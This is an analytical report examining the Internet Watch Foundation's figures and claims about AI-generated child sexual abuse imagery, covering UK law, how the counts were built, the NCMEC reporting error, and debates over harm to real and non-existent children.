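# Criticism and debate over the Internet Watch Foundation's claims about AI-generated child abuse imagery

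## What does the IWF say about AI-generated abuse imagery, and what is disputed?

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds images and videos of child sexual abuse, known as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and gets them taken off the internet. The Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organisation, says on its wiki page *Internet Watch Foundation* that the Metropolitan Police and a trade association of internet providers set up the IWF in 1996. Since 2023 the IWF has warned that people are using generative AI to produce growing amounts of CSAM. It calls this material AI CSAM, whether AI made all or only part of an image, and wants governments to outlaw all of it, along with AI models built to make it.

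Nobody in this debate seriously disputes that AI-generated abuse imagery exists. The debate is about how much the IWF's figures can show, who is harmed by an image made without abusing a child, and how far the criminal law should reach.

### The hotline and its powers

Most of the IWF's work runs through a hotline. The public, police forces, foreign hotlines and more than 200 member organisations send it suspected material, and analysts in the UK check every report by hand, according to the IWF's *Where Our Reports Come From*. In 2025 the analysts assessed 451,210 reports and confirmed that 311,610 contained or linked to CSAM, according to the summary of the IWF's annual report (2026). A confirmed report, or "actioned report", usually stands for one web address. The Register (2015) noted that one address may hold a single image or a great many.

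If abuse imagery is hosted on a British server, the IWF works with the hosting company and the police to take it down. If it is hosted abroad, the IWF works with hotlines and police forces in other countries. The charity also compiles a list of web addresses for internet providers to block.

The IWF describes the internet industry as its main funder, alongside a grant from Nominet, which runs the .uk domain registry. The Charity Commission's *Internet Watch Foundation* entry lists income of £6.95 million for the year to March 2024, including a government grant of £370,000. The IWF's board has seats for three industry trustees and eight people from outside the industry, including the chair.

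The IWF's legal position sets it apart from other campaigning charities. British courts have interpreted the offence of "making" an indecent image of a child very broadly. Downloading a picture to a screen can count, according to *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales. An analyst who opens a suspect page to check it is therefore doing something that would normally be a crime. In 2003 Parliament added a defence for people who need to make a copy to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The *Memorandum of Understanding* between the CPS and the country's police chiefs explains how that defence protects the IWF, which assesses images on behalf of the police. The charity may also keep a set of images for up to two years to train staff at internet companies and develop software that recognises abuse images.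 The memorandum warns that anyone else who goes looking for this material without a legitimate duty to do so will be liable to prosecution.

A statistician or journalist who doubts an IWF count of AI-generated images therefore cannot open the files and count again. The IWF had an academic, Jeffrey DeMarco, review its annual report for 2025, but most outsiders have to trust the IWF's classification of the images.

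The IWF is also one of the few hotlines anywhere that are allowed to search for abuse material themselves. Until 2014 it could only act on what other people reported. After the murders of two children, Tia Sharp and April Jones, the CPS and the police revised their memorandum to let IWF analysts search for material. Confirmed reports rose from 13,182 in 2013 to 68,092 in 2015, an increase that the IWF itself linked to the new searches. Some of the rise may have come from new material, but a hotline that starts searching will find more even if the amount of material hasn't grown. The same caution applies to the IWF's later figures on AI.

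### Terms

UK law divides illegal images into two classes based on how they look, regardless of how they were made.

The more serious class consists of photographs and pseudo-photographs, which are created images that look like photographs. Prosecutors should prosecute an image as a photograph if it would look like one when printed. A child is anyone under 18. The IWF's *Our MOU, the law and assessing content* explains that an image qualifies if it appears to be a photograph and appears to show a child, even if it is not based on a real person. Making, sharing and possessing such images are all offences.

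The other class is prohibited images, which are drawings, cartoons and computer graphics that nobody would mistake for a photograph. Possessing one is a separate offence under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009. The test is stricter than for photographs, which need only be indecent. A prohibited image must be pornographic and also grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene. AI can produce images of either class, but nearly all the AI material that the IWF acts on looks photographic. In 2025, 82 items were prohibited images and roughly 8,000 were realistic.

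For sentencing, photographs and pseudo-photographs are graded into three categories of severity. Category A covers penetrative sexual activity, sexual activity with an animal, and sadism. Category B covers non-penetrative sexual activity, and Category C covers all other indecent images. When the IWF describes AI material as increasingly severe, it relies largely on the share in Category A. The category is based on what an image depicts. In a recording of real abuse, this is also evidence of what somebody did to a child, but in an AI image it may not be.

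A further distinction, between manipulated and wholly synthetic images, matters less in British courts than in the debate about harm. A manipulated image is an image of a real, identifiable child that someone has altered or extended with AI. A wholly synthetic image depicts no identifiable real child, though the model that produced it may have been trained on images of real children. Some manipulated images show a known victim, a child whose past abuse was recorded and whom analysts recognise from images in circulation. In *Harm without limits* (2026), the IWF's most recent full report on AI, chief executive Kerry Smith writes that recognising the victim is often the only way her analysts can tell that an image is synthetic, because they know the child and know that the event never took place.

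Much of the philosophical and legal argument concerns only wholly synthetic images. The term AI CSAM and the IWF's headline totals cover both kinds, so a critic and the charity can easily use the same words while discussing different images.

### From the first cases to October 2026

The IWF began recording AI-generated material in May 2023. Between 24 May and 30 June it investigated 29 reports and confirmed AI CSAM at seven web addresses, some of which may also have held non-AI abuse images. When the IWF (2023) announced this in July, its then chief executive, Susie Hargreaves, asked the prime minister to make the threat the top priority at the global AI summit he was to host later that year, but said the IWF was not yet seeing these images in huge numbers. Much of the case was still a forecast. Dan Sexton, the charity's chief technical officer, worried about what would happen if AI images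 became indistinguishable from real ones.

A full report followed in October 2023 on how offenders were using the technology and what might come next. An update in July 2024 documented the first wholly synthetic videos that the IWF's analysts had seen in circulation. The videos were crude and analysts could easily tell them from real footage, but the IWF predicted that later ones would be harder to distinguish.

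In *Harm without limits*, published in March 2026, the IWF argues that its forecasts have come true. The report draws on hotline data, the accounts of IWF analysts and conversations among offenders that the analysts had observed. The IWF found 3,443 AI videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. In October 2026, it announced that it had assessed more AI images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025, according to *Immer mehr KI-Bilder von Kindesmissbrauch im Netz* (2026) by the Belgian broadcaster BRF.

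### What the IWF claims

The IWF makes four main claims about AI CSAM, and it is worth keeping them apart, because they need quite different kinds of evidence.

One of the IWF's claims is that AI-generated abuse imagery is growing and becoming more severe. The IWF calls it "widespread and growing", but accepts that it is still a small part of all the child sexual abuse material its analysts deal with. On severity, it points out that a larger share of AI videos than of other criminal videos fell into Category A in 2025.

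It also claims that AI CSAM revictimises real children. Offenders alter recordings of known victims and train models on them, so a survivor whose abuse ended years ago may have to live with new images of events that never happened. The charity argues more broadly that AI-generated sexual imagery of children does real and lasting harm even when the physical abuse it depicts did not take place, and that it makes no difference to the victim whether an image came from a camera or software. This is easy to accept for manipulated images, but applying it to a wholly synthetic image requires first saying who the victim is.

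The IWF's third claim is that viewing AI CSAM feeds sexual interest in children, makes violence against them seem normal and increases the risk that a viewer will go on to abuse a child in person. It rejects the suggestion that such images could be a safe substitute, saying that no evidence supports it. A hotline's own records cannot establish how viewing such images affects behaviour.

Finally, the IWF argues that AI CSAM makes police work harder. Investigators may spend time trying to identify a child who does not exist while a real one waits for help, and defendants may claim that a genuine recording of abuse is an AI fake. Sexton raised the problem of wasted time in 2023, and the National Crime Agency, which leads British policing of serious and organised crime, gave a similar warning alongside him. This argument would hold even if wholly synthetic images had no effect on viewers.

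### What it wants

The IWF's first demand is that every form of AI CSAM be a crime. This is already mostly the law in Britain, where a realistic AI image counts as a pseudo-photograph, so the IWF is mainly addressing other countries. In the EU, for example, it opposes a proposed personal-use exemption that would let member states leave some privately held synthetic material unpunished.

The IWF also wants to outlaw AI models designed to produce CSAM. It supports a British offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying such a model (the image-generator offence) and a similar proposal from the European Parliament. This goes further than a ban on images, because someone could commit the offence without producing any.

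The IWF also wants AI products to be safe by design. *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) calls on the British government to make companies evaluate and safeguard their models before release. Alongside it, the IWF published a Savanta poll of 2,204 UK adults, 82% of whom wanted regulation to ensure that AI systems are safe by design. The poll is decent evidence that the idea is popular, but not that it would work. The IWF welcomed the government's move to let designated bodies, including the IWF itself, test AI models, and it has offered to act as an independent auditor.

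Some of this is already happening. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) describes new provisions of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 December 2026 and prohibit certain AI systems that generate or manipulate CSAM. In October, BRF reported, the IWF appealed to the EU for lasting legal certainty for technology companies that search for abuse material and delete it. That request is part of a separate, older dispute over privacy and scanning people's messages, and one can take either side in it without having a view on synthetic images.

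### The three disputes and who is in them

The IWF's totals count the material its analysts find and confirm, but headlines often present them as the amount of AI-generated child sexual abuse material in the world. The dispute is over what a rise in the IWF's totals shows about the amount worldwide.

An image of a real child has an obvious victim, but if an image does not show a real child, the case for harm has to rest on the images used to train the model, on what viewers go on to do, or on some wrong to children in general.

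Even people who find wholly synthetic images repugnant disagree about whether possessing them in private should be a crime and whether an AI model can be contraband in the way an image can.

The dispute about counting is the only one mainly about the IWF itself, because the figures are its own. The National Crime Agency and many other child-protection bodies share the IWF's position on harm and the criminal law, so objections to that position would apply even if the IWF had published nothing about AI.

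The child-protection side includes INHOPE, a network of 58 hotlines around the world, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose survey of survivors the IWF cites. It also includes survivors such as Mara Wilson, a former child actor whose picture offenders used in abuse images. In January 2026 she wrote about what AI now makes it possible to do to others. Civil-liberties groups worry about censorship and surveillance. The Open Rights Group criticises the IWF by name, but its complaint is about the IWF's blocking list, which it says internet providers use to censor their services, and not about AI. Legal scholars such as Riana Pfefferkorn have examined whether the US Constitution protects private possession of AI CSAM, and philosophers ask whether an image of a child who does not exist can wrong anyone.

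Some AI developers are members of the IWF and work with it on safety, but the IWF also wants the government to make them test their products.

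## Do the IWF's figures show what the headlines say?

The IWF's figures partly support the headlines. They are good evidence that AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse went from rare to common between 2024 and 2025, but much weaker evidence of how much AI CSAM exists or how fast the amount is growing. The IWF counts several different things, and those counts did not all move in the same direction in 2025.

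The table covers only realistic material. The 2024 counts come from the IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* and the 2025 counts from its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The 2024 figure for still images is the total minus the 13 videos.

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actioned reports | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Images and videos together | 7,063 | 8,029 | +14% |
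| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| Still images | 7,050 | 4,586 | −35% |

A journalist could truthfully report any of these changes. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* used the number of reports, CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* used the number of videos, and Desmarais (2026), in *‘Infinite violations’*, reported a 14% surge for Euronews. The 14% excludes prohibited images, such as cartoons, of which the IWF found 581 in 2024 and 82 in 2025. With those included, the total rose by only 6%.

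### Videos rose while still images fell

Readers can learn almost nothing from the percentage rise in AI videos, which is enormous because the IWF found so few in 2024. Halfway through 2025, The Japan Times reported that the IWF had found 1,286, a rise of 64,200% from two a year earlier. By the end of the year the IWF had found more than twice as many, but the rise given in its *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) was smaller, at 26,362%, because the comparison was now with 13 videos instead of two. The IWF later added three videos to its count, which raised the figure by another 23 percentage points.

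The increase from 13 AI videos to 3,443 is still hard to dismiss. AI videos went from about 0.03% of criminal videos to about 5%, which extra viewing can't produce unless the analysts also changed where they looked. Analysts did watch more video, and the IWF's *Analysis of Video Severity* acknowledges that this may explain part of the 50% rise in criminal videos of all kinds. An obvious technical cause of the increase in AI videos is that developers released several openly available video models in 2025, which the IWF thinks may have contributed.

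The number of still images fell by about a third, but in its March 2026 press release the IWF described a "combined surge in still images and videos". It did not mention the fall in that release or in the January one. Elsewhere, the IWF offers a plausible reason for the fall, that people making this material may have switched from stills to video. It adds that it does not record such a shift and is relying on what its analysts say they have seen.

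The number of AI stills then rose again. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reported that the IWF had assessed 6,310 in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025. BRF gave the same number. Both used a 2025 total of 4,512, but the IWF's annual data lists 4,586, which would make the rise 38%.

This comparison sets half a year against a full year, so it understates how much the pace increased. The IWF was finding about 1,050 AI stills a month in early 2026, up from roughly 380 a month in 2025. But 2025 was an unusually low year. The early 2026 pace was about 80% higher than the 2024 average of just under 590 a month. That large two-year increase is a better guide to the trend than either the drop in 2025 or the rebound after it. The October figures covered only stills, so they don't show whether the number of videos kept growing.

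### Reports, files and large collections

Reports rose by 154% in 2025 while the number of files rose by only 14%, because analysts found AI CSAM at many more addresses but with fewer files at each. On average, an actioned report of realistic AI material contained about 37 images or videos in 2024 and about 16 in 2025.

The number of reports therefore better indicates the material's spread across the web, while the number of files better indicates its volume. Neither number is very stable, because a single address may hold one file or thousands. The 14% rise in 2025 amounts to 966 files, so finding or missing one large collection could have created or erased it.

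File counts are also hard to interpret for AI material. The IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* explains that analysts do not need to assess an identical copy twice, because software recognises its digital fingerprint. However, the software treats an image as new if even one pixel has changed. Someone with an image generator can make dozens of slightly different pictures of the same imaginary scene, and each would be a separate file. A thousand AI images could therefore come from many people or from one person in an afternoon. The IWF notes that creators make large sets of images of the same child, and that its figures do not necessarily represent unique individuals.

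The longer series also has a weak starting point. The IWF acted on 51 AI reports in 2023, 42 of which contained realistic imagery, and 245 in 2024, an increase of 380%. But it only started recording AI material in May 2023, so part of that increase comes from comparing a partial year with a full one.

### How much of the total is AI?

AI-generated material has so far been a small share of what the IWF records. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* puts AI images at 1% of the 449,298 criminal images its analysts recorded in 2025. The share was higher for videos, at about 5% of 63,682, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. AI accounted for roughly 1.6% of images and videos combined.

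The IWF says openly that AI imagery is a small share of the material it confirms as criminal, and usually adds that the share is growing quickly. Both statements are true. In 2025 it confirmed more than 60 criminal files without an AI label for every one it labelled as AI, so a reader who sees only the percentage increase will badly misjudge the scale.

These figures may understate AI's share of newly made material. The IWF also assesses files from the Child Abuse Image Database, a Home Office collection of images and videos gathered by British police, and says this work affects its video totals. If much of the police material is old, AI's share of the total will be smaller than its share of files made in 2025. The IWF's published totals don't separate old recordings from new ones, so readers can't tell how large this effect is.

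### Is AI material more severe?

The IWF has a reasonable case about videos. In 2025 its assessors put 65% of AI videos in Category A, the most severe level, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. The IWF takes this as proof that people are using AI to create more violent content.

The gap may well reflect what AI users want, as the IWF believes, but it doesn't prove it, because the two groups differ in more than the use of AI. The non-AI group includes footage that offenders groomed or tricked children into recording of themselves. An offender manipulating a child through a webcam has less control over the content than someone using an AI model, who can choose whatever they want to see. Confirming the IWF's explanation would require a comparison with similar non-AI videos.

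AI-generated still images were more likely than other stills to be in Category A, the most severe level (23% against 15%). But most were in Category C, the least severe, which was also more common among AI stills than others (64% against 50%). Only about 13% were in Category B, compared with 35% of other stills.

AI stills may even have become less severe in 2025. The IWF says that 47% of the AI images it assessed in 2024 and 2025 combined were in Category C. If the share was 64% in 2025, it must have been about 36% in 2024. This is a rough calculation from rounded figures, but it conflicts with the claim that AI imagery in general is becoming more extreme. That claim has much better support for videos alone.

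### One forum in 2023

The most widely repeated early figures came from a different kind of count. The IWF's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) examined a single dark-web forum, which people can reach only with special software, and found that users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images there in one month.

The analysts excluded 9,146 of these images because they either did not show children or were clearly not criminal, which left 11,108 that seemed most likely to break the law. Twelve analysts spent a combined 87.5 hours on those, or about 28 seconds per image. They judged 2,978 to be criminal, of which 2,562 were realistic images and 416 were prohibited ones. Criminal images made up 27% of those the analysts selected, but 15% of all those posted.

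It is easy to apply the 27% to the wrong total, as *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) does. The paper states that the IWF identified over 20,000 images and that 27% of them were illegal under UK law. That would be almost 5,500 criminal images, nearly twice as many as the IWF found. The IWF set out its steps clearly, so the mistake is the paper's, but it makes little difference there because the paper is about harm, not quantity.

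The forum study is more useful as a warning about the annual totals, which do not include it. Analysts found 2,562 realistic criminal images on one forum in one month, compared with 7,063 images and videos across all the AI reports they acted on in 2024. Adding one or two such forums to the annual count could change it by more than any yearly rise in the combined total so far.

### What the analysts cannot see

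The IWF does not claim to measure how much AI CSAM exists. Its *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* (2026) warns that the findings "should not be interpreted as a measure of global prevalence". The IWF also says its AI total depends partly on where analysts search and what the public reports. A team of 17 analysts does the searching, handles public reports and watches for new trends.

The IWF's remit does not cover encrypted chats and other peer-to-peer networks, or most material behind a paywall. The IWF also cannot see images that somebody makes on a home computer and never shares. It calls what it can observe "only a partial view", and says that the number of AI models for making CSAM is probably far greater than monitoring can reveal.

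This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the IWF has exaggerated the amount of AI CSAM in the world. The true amount is almost certainly larger than 8,029 files. But this doesn't show how fast the amount is growing, because the count can also rise when analysts search more widely, as in 2014, or when offenders move from private channels to public websites.

The IWF has a second reason to think it undercounts AI-generated images. In its account of the 2024 figures, it said that analysts labelled an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata (information stored in the file, such as the software that made it) suggested so. Analysts would therefore count a convincing AI image with no such clue as an ordinary photograph.

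In March 2026, Desmarais described a somewhat broader rule, under which analysts also apply the label if they see obvious mistakes in the picture or if the victim says it is AI. If the IWF widened its rule between 2024 and 2025, some of the change between those years would come from the labelling, but two short descriptions are not enough to establish that it did.

Under either rule, the count should get less reliable as the technology improves. Analysts used to notice that many AI images looked too polished. One analyst wrote that this no longer worked in 2025, because many of the images had become as grainy and badly lit as real photographs. The 35% fall in stills may therefore have happened because people made fewer of them or because analysts missed more of them, and the published data can't separate these explanations. Analysts could also count real material as AI, for instance if somebody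 posts a real recording and describes it as AI.

The best check on the trend is evidence that doesn't depend on where IWF analysts search. A little comes from Stop It Now, a British helpline for people worried about their own sexual behaviour. It reported in January 2026 that the number of callers who mentioned using AI to view or create abuse images had doubled in a year. Callers are not a random sample of offenders, and publicity about AI may have prompted some to mention it. But the doubling is consistent with steady growth, and it is a more believable guide to the trend than a 260-fold increase.

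Children themselves are also reporting more suspected fakes. Report Remove lets under-18s in the UK ask the IWF to block sexual images of themselves. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who thought an image of them was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI, and use of the service has been growing generally.

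### Who checks the count?

The IWF produces the figures and also uses them in its campaigning. Its January release opened with a warning that AI tools would become "child sexual abuse machines" without urgent action, and its March release presented the annual total alongside an opinion poll on regulation.

That gives the IWF a motive to present its data in the most alarming way, though not necessarily to invent it. The campaigning is visible in its choice of numbers. The IWF led with the figure for videos in January, when stills were down, and with the figure for stills in October, when they were up. Each figure was accurate, but someone who read only the press releases would think everything had risen every time.

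A five-person quality-assurance team gives the IWF some protection against simple mistakes by checking whether assessments are accurate and consistent. The team reports to a different director from the rest of the hotline. But outside researchers can't lawfully open the files to check the assessments themselves.

Outsiders can't easily examine the IWF's images, but they can check its published statistics, which contain a few minor errors. The IWF gives a two-year total of 15,036 AI images and videos, but its annual figures add up to 15,092. One passage on severity apparently swaps the words "images" and "videos", so it compares AI videos with non-AI images and AI images with non-AI videos. The IWF's breakdown of the 50% rise in criminal videos lists increases of 29%, 14% and 214% for the three categories and says that each is a share of the previous year's total. If so, they should add up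 to 50%. These errors don't change the main findings, but they suggest that the statistics need outside scrutiny.

The IWF deserves credit for publishing the totals and caveats that make all of these limits visible, even if the caveats rarely appear in the headlines.

### The American count that went wrong

A much bigger statistical failure occurred in the United States and did not involve the IWF. American technology companies report suspected CSAM to a tipline at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). In July 2025, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-related CSAM in six months, up from 67,000 in all of 2024. The newspaper said in its headline that AI-generated images were flooding the internet.

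About 380,000 of those reports came from Amazon. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that, according to Amazon, none of them concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had been scanning its AI training data for matches with known abuse images, and had ticked a box marked "Generative AI" when it reported them. It had also set its software to flag even doubtful matches, which produced a high proportion of false alarms. At least 78% of all the reports therefore did not concern AI-generated images, and some of the reported material was probably not CSAM.

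In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn blamed the design of the form as well as Amazon. Companies ticked the same box for an AI-generated image, a user's written request for one, or an old photograph in a training set. She wrote that NCMEC had known for at least a year that companies used the box in different ways, yet let the public misunderstanding continue for six months. During that time, the press release for a Senate bill cited the New York Times article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating.

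NCMEC replied that it was already modernising its reporting system, but that a better form would help only if companies filled it in properly. Amazon's reports had not included the files in question. An NCMEC official told Bloomberg that, apart from Amazon's, AI-related reports had arrived in "really, really small volumes".

The IWF does not make this mistake, because its analysts look at the material before they record it as AI CSAM. That is also why its numbers are so much smaller. In the six months when NCMEC logged 485,000 AI-related reports, the IWF recorded 210 web pages.

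## Who is harmed when no child was abused to make the image?

The IWF's case is strongest when an AI image shows a real child. When an image shows nobody real, the case depends on weaker arguments about training data, viewers and police time. The evidence on viewers is much weaker than the IWF's March 2026 report suggests.

### Four kinds of image

Manipulated images include new images of known victims and sexual images made from ordinary photographs of children who may never have been abused. Some wholly synthetic images come from models trained on abuse images. Others may not, since Ó Ciardha and colleagues accept that a model can produce AI CSAM without having been trained on abuse images.

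The table sets out which of the IWF's arguments could apply to each kind of image, assuming the argument is sound.

| Image | Harms an identifiable child | Exploits abuse images in training | Affects viewers | Sends police after a child who doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New image of a known victim | Yes | Often | Possibly | No |
| Sexual image made from an ordinary photograph | Yes | Sometimes | Possibly | No |
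| No identifiable child, model trained on abuse images | No | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| No identifiable child, no abuse images in training | No | No | Possibly | Yes |

People on both sides use evidence about one row to draw conclusions about another. In *Harm without limits*, an IWF analyst says of AI CSAM that "there's a very real victim here". The remark is plainly right about survivors, whom the passage discusses, but it can't be extended to the bottom row.

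### Children who can be identified

The IWF's best evidence of harm concerns known victims. One of them, whom its analysts call Olivia, was abused between the ages of three and eight, and the analysts know her from recordings of that abuse. She is now in her twenties, and the IWF has found AI models that offenders trained on those recordings to produce new images of her.

Another survivor, Megan, told the Guardian in 2024 that AI had made her trauma feel ongoing, more than a decade after the abuse. She feared that altered images could give the false impression that the abuse had not harmed her, or that she had enjoyed it. Copies of an old recording do not misrepresent the abuse in this way.

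The IWF supports these accounts with a 2017 survey of survivors by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. Nearly 70% of those surveyed constantly feared that someone who had seen the images would recognise them, and 30% said this had already happened. Two-thirds said the endless circulation of the images was a central source of trauma.

The survey concerned conventional recordings and predates today's image generators, so it can't show how survivors respond to AI images. But survivors' fear of being recognized should extend to any realistic image with their face. The survey doesn't support claims about images that resemble nobody. Ó Ciardha and colleagues think the known harms of circulation are almost certain to persist with AI, but say it is not yet clear whether AI images cause a distinct pattern of trauma.

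The IWF says AI CSAM is "often" created using real victims of abuse, but gives no count. In December 2025 its analysts found 202 custom models on one forum, some of them built to reproduce identified victims, though the IWF doesn't say how many. This is a gap in its case, because its strongest argument applies only to images of real children, and nobody can tell what share of AI CSAM those images make up.

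*Generative AI (GAI)*, from NCMEC, the American clearing house, reports that more than 275 direct victims of AI CSAM were identified in 2024 and 2025. In many cases, the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. The figure is a minimum count of children and gives little indication of what share of images involve such victims.

Children can be harmed when their ordinary photographs are turned into sexual images, even if they had not been abused before. In a 2023 case in Spain, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward, and investigators linked 11 boys to making or circulating the images. Ó Ciardha and colleagues report that victims of such images describe humiliation, anxiety and a loss of control over their own image, even though the sexual content is fake.

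The number of such children is uncertain. The IWF says that in a study by UNICEF, INTERPOL and the child-protection network ECPAT, at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries "disclosed" that someone had made sexual deepfakes of them in the past year. This must be an estimate scaled up from a survey, since researchers can't have heard from 1.2 million children. After 52 interviews between mid-2024 and early 2025, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) found the prevalence in American schools unclear but apparently "not overwhelmingly high".

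### Images of nobody

The IWF can still point to a victim when a wholly synthetic image comes from a model trained on abuse images, because somebody used a record of a child's abuse, without consent, to produce more sexual material. I would separate two situations, because the connection to the child is much closer in one than in the other.

Offenders who build custom models deliberately train them on abuse images, which gives the originals a new use. Davy and Lundrigan, in *Artificial intelligence-produced child sexual abuse material* (2024), found forum members sharing real abuse images for this purpose. This sharing harms the children in those images, whatever the generated image looks like.

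With a general-purpose model, the connection between a generated image and the abused children in the training data can be very weak. In 2023 a Stanford researcher found links to CSAM in a dataset of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train popular image generators. The dataset's publishers later released a cleaned version. The developers should have checked the data, but it is hard to argue that every picture from such a model harms the few children whose abuse was in the data, because that argument would apply equally to the model's pictures of landscapes.

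When an image was made without any abuse material, the remaining objection may be moral. The legal scholar Suzanne Ost asked in the title of a 2010 article whether criminalising fabricated images was "a matter of harm or morality". Supporters who justify a ban by harm need to show that somebody is worse off, but they can argue on moral grounds that treating children as sexual objects is wrong even when no particular child suffers.

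Kerry Smith's foreword to *Harm without limits* seems to draw on both ideas. She calls every item of AI CSAM a violation of the rights to safety, dignity and "childhood itself". Many people would agree with this claim, but hotline data could not confirm it. Ost was writing about the law long before the IWF's AI campaign, so she was questioning a widely shared position rather than criticising the charity.

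### Could synthetic images replace real ones?

The best-known philosophical case against the IWF's position also predates its work on AI. According to Ó Ciardha and colleagues, the philosophers Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Braanen Sterri made two main arguments about computer-generated material in 2018. The first is that making and using sexual material may not be inherently harmful if no real child is involved, and the second is that such material might prevent abuse by giving some people an alternative.

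These arguments are independent. Someone could think that a wholly synthetic image wrongs nobody and still doubt that it prevents abuse. If such images did prevent abuse, even people who find them immoral would have a reason to tolerate them.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply that the material offenders use differs from what the philosophers imagine. AI CSAM often shows real children, and people can tailor it to be more extreme than earlier material. Ó Ciardha and colleagues also reject the comparison with supervised drug treatment. A clinic can control a patient's dose, whereas someone with an image generator can make as much as they like in private, and may belong to online communities that encourage them to go further.

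Part of this reply is irrelevant, because the argument already excludes images of identifiable children, including the paper's examples of teenagers making images of their classmates. But the practical point is a good one. Soloveva's *CSAM Perpetrator Research Report* summarises a survey by the Finnish charity Protect Children, which asked people who viewed AI CSAM what kinds they viewed. Some 77% said wholly AI-generated material and 64% said altered images of real children. At least 41% must therefore have viewed both, so for many users the synthetic material clearly hasn't replaced images of real children.

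The survey can't rule out that some people stop searching for CSAM on the dark web and make AI images at home instead. It recruited people who were searching there, so anyone who had stopped would have been unlikely to see it. Three in five respondents also said they couldn't tell AI images from real ones, which makes their answers about what they viewed less reliable.

Davy and Lundrigan also found mixed evidence in a sample of 600 results from a search of forum discussions in 2023. Some members lost interest in an image once they learned that it was AI-generated, which counts against the idea that AI images would replace recordings of real abuse for them. Others liked AI images, and some escalated to making more severe ones. The researchers did not measure whether anyone went on to abuse a child or viewed fewer recordings of real abuse.

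Ó Ciardha and colleagues say their argument does not rule out that a carefully controlled form of synthetic material, distinct from AI CSAM, could help some people avoid offending. The material could not depict real children or be built from images of them, and researchers would have to test it to strict standards. They therefore leave Moen and Sterri's idea open as a research question but reject it as a defence of the material now in circulation.

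### Does viewing lead to abuse?

The IWF's main evidence that viewing CSAM leads people to seek contact with children is Protect Children's *CSAM Users in the Dark Web* (Insoll, Ovaska and Vaaranen-Valkonen, 2021). According to the IWF, 44% of 5,171 respondents said that viewing CSAM had made them think about seeking direct contact with children, and 37% said they had sought it after viewing.

The IWF says that a 2022 study, *Risk Factors for Child Sexual Abuse Material Users Contacting Children Online* by Insoll, Ovaska and colleagues, "reinforced" these findings. The study reported that 42% of 1,546 respondents had sought contact with children online after viewing abuse material. But both sets of results came from the same survey, "Help us to help you", and Protect Children describes the 2021 report as the survey's preliminary results, so the samples probably overlap. The IWF's report is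 wrong to present the later paper as separate support, and doing so makes the evidence look broader than it is.

When people entered known CSAM terms into certain dark-web search engines, they saw links to the survey and a self-help programme instead of search results. The survey could therefore reach people the police had never caught, whereas most earlier studies relied on convicted or otherwise known offenders.

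It also produced an unusual sample. For the 2022 paper, 108,330 people opened the survey, 9,282 began answering and 4,044 submitted their answers. After the researchers removed incomplete responses and people who did not report using CSAM, 1,546 remained, about 1.4% of those who had opened the survey. A separate survey, "No need for help", appeared alongside this one, so people worried about their behaviour may have been more likely to choose this survey.

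In the survey, 24% of respondents who had never told anyone about their CSAM use had sought contact with a child, compared with 66% of those who had thought about telling someone. If people inclined to confide were also more inclined to answer the survey, 42% could be well above the true figure for CSAM users in general. Insoll and colleagues point out that it could also be too low, because people may hide crimes even in an anonymous survey.

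The 42% includes everyone who gave an answer other than "never", including the 19% of the sample who chose "rarely". The survey did not ask why respondents had sought contact or whether they meant to meet a child. Still, 10% said they sought contact weekly or nearly every time they viewed such material, which is alarming even in an unrepresentative sample.

Frequency of use was the best predictor of seeking contact. Of those who viewed illegal material occasionally, 23% had sought contact, compared with 61% of daily users. This could be because viewing makes people more dangerous, or because a stronger sexual interest in children leads people both to view more and to seek contact. Some offenders start using CSAM only after they have abused a child. A single survey can't separate these explanations, so the IWF overstates the results when it says they demonstrate "a clear link" between viewing,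 desensitisation and lower inhibition.

Insoll and colleagues cite a 2011 meta-analysis in which 12% of CSAM offenders had an official record of a contact offence against a child. In studies that relied on self-reports, 55% admitted to one. These figures show that many CSAM offenders have also abused children, but not that one behaviour causes the other.

A population study by Milton Diamond and colleagues (2011) suggests the opposite. It found that reported child sexual abuse fell in the Czech Republic after the country legalised pornography, including during a long period when possessing child pornography was not illegal. Ó Ciardha and colleagues object that this was a natural experiment, without the controls needed to isolate a cause. The objection is sound because the country was also leaving communism, which could have changed policing, family life and people's willingness to report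 abuse.

None of these studies tested wholly synthetic images. The Protect Children survey asked about CSAM in general, and the Czech data long predate image generators. A proper experiment would randomly assign people to view abuse imagery, which no ethics committee could approve. Ofcom's *New research to support global efforts to tackle child sexual abuse* (2026) reports on Protect Children's newer survey of 20,592 people, of whom 29% had viewed AI CSAM and 10% had created it. Some respondents warned that AI material could lead to escalation. Their warnings deserve attention, but they aren't evidence of how often escalation happens.

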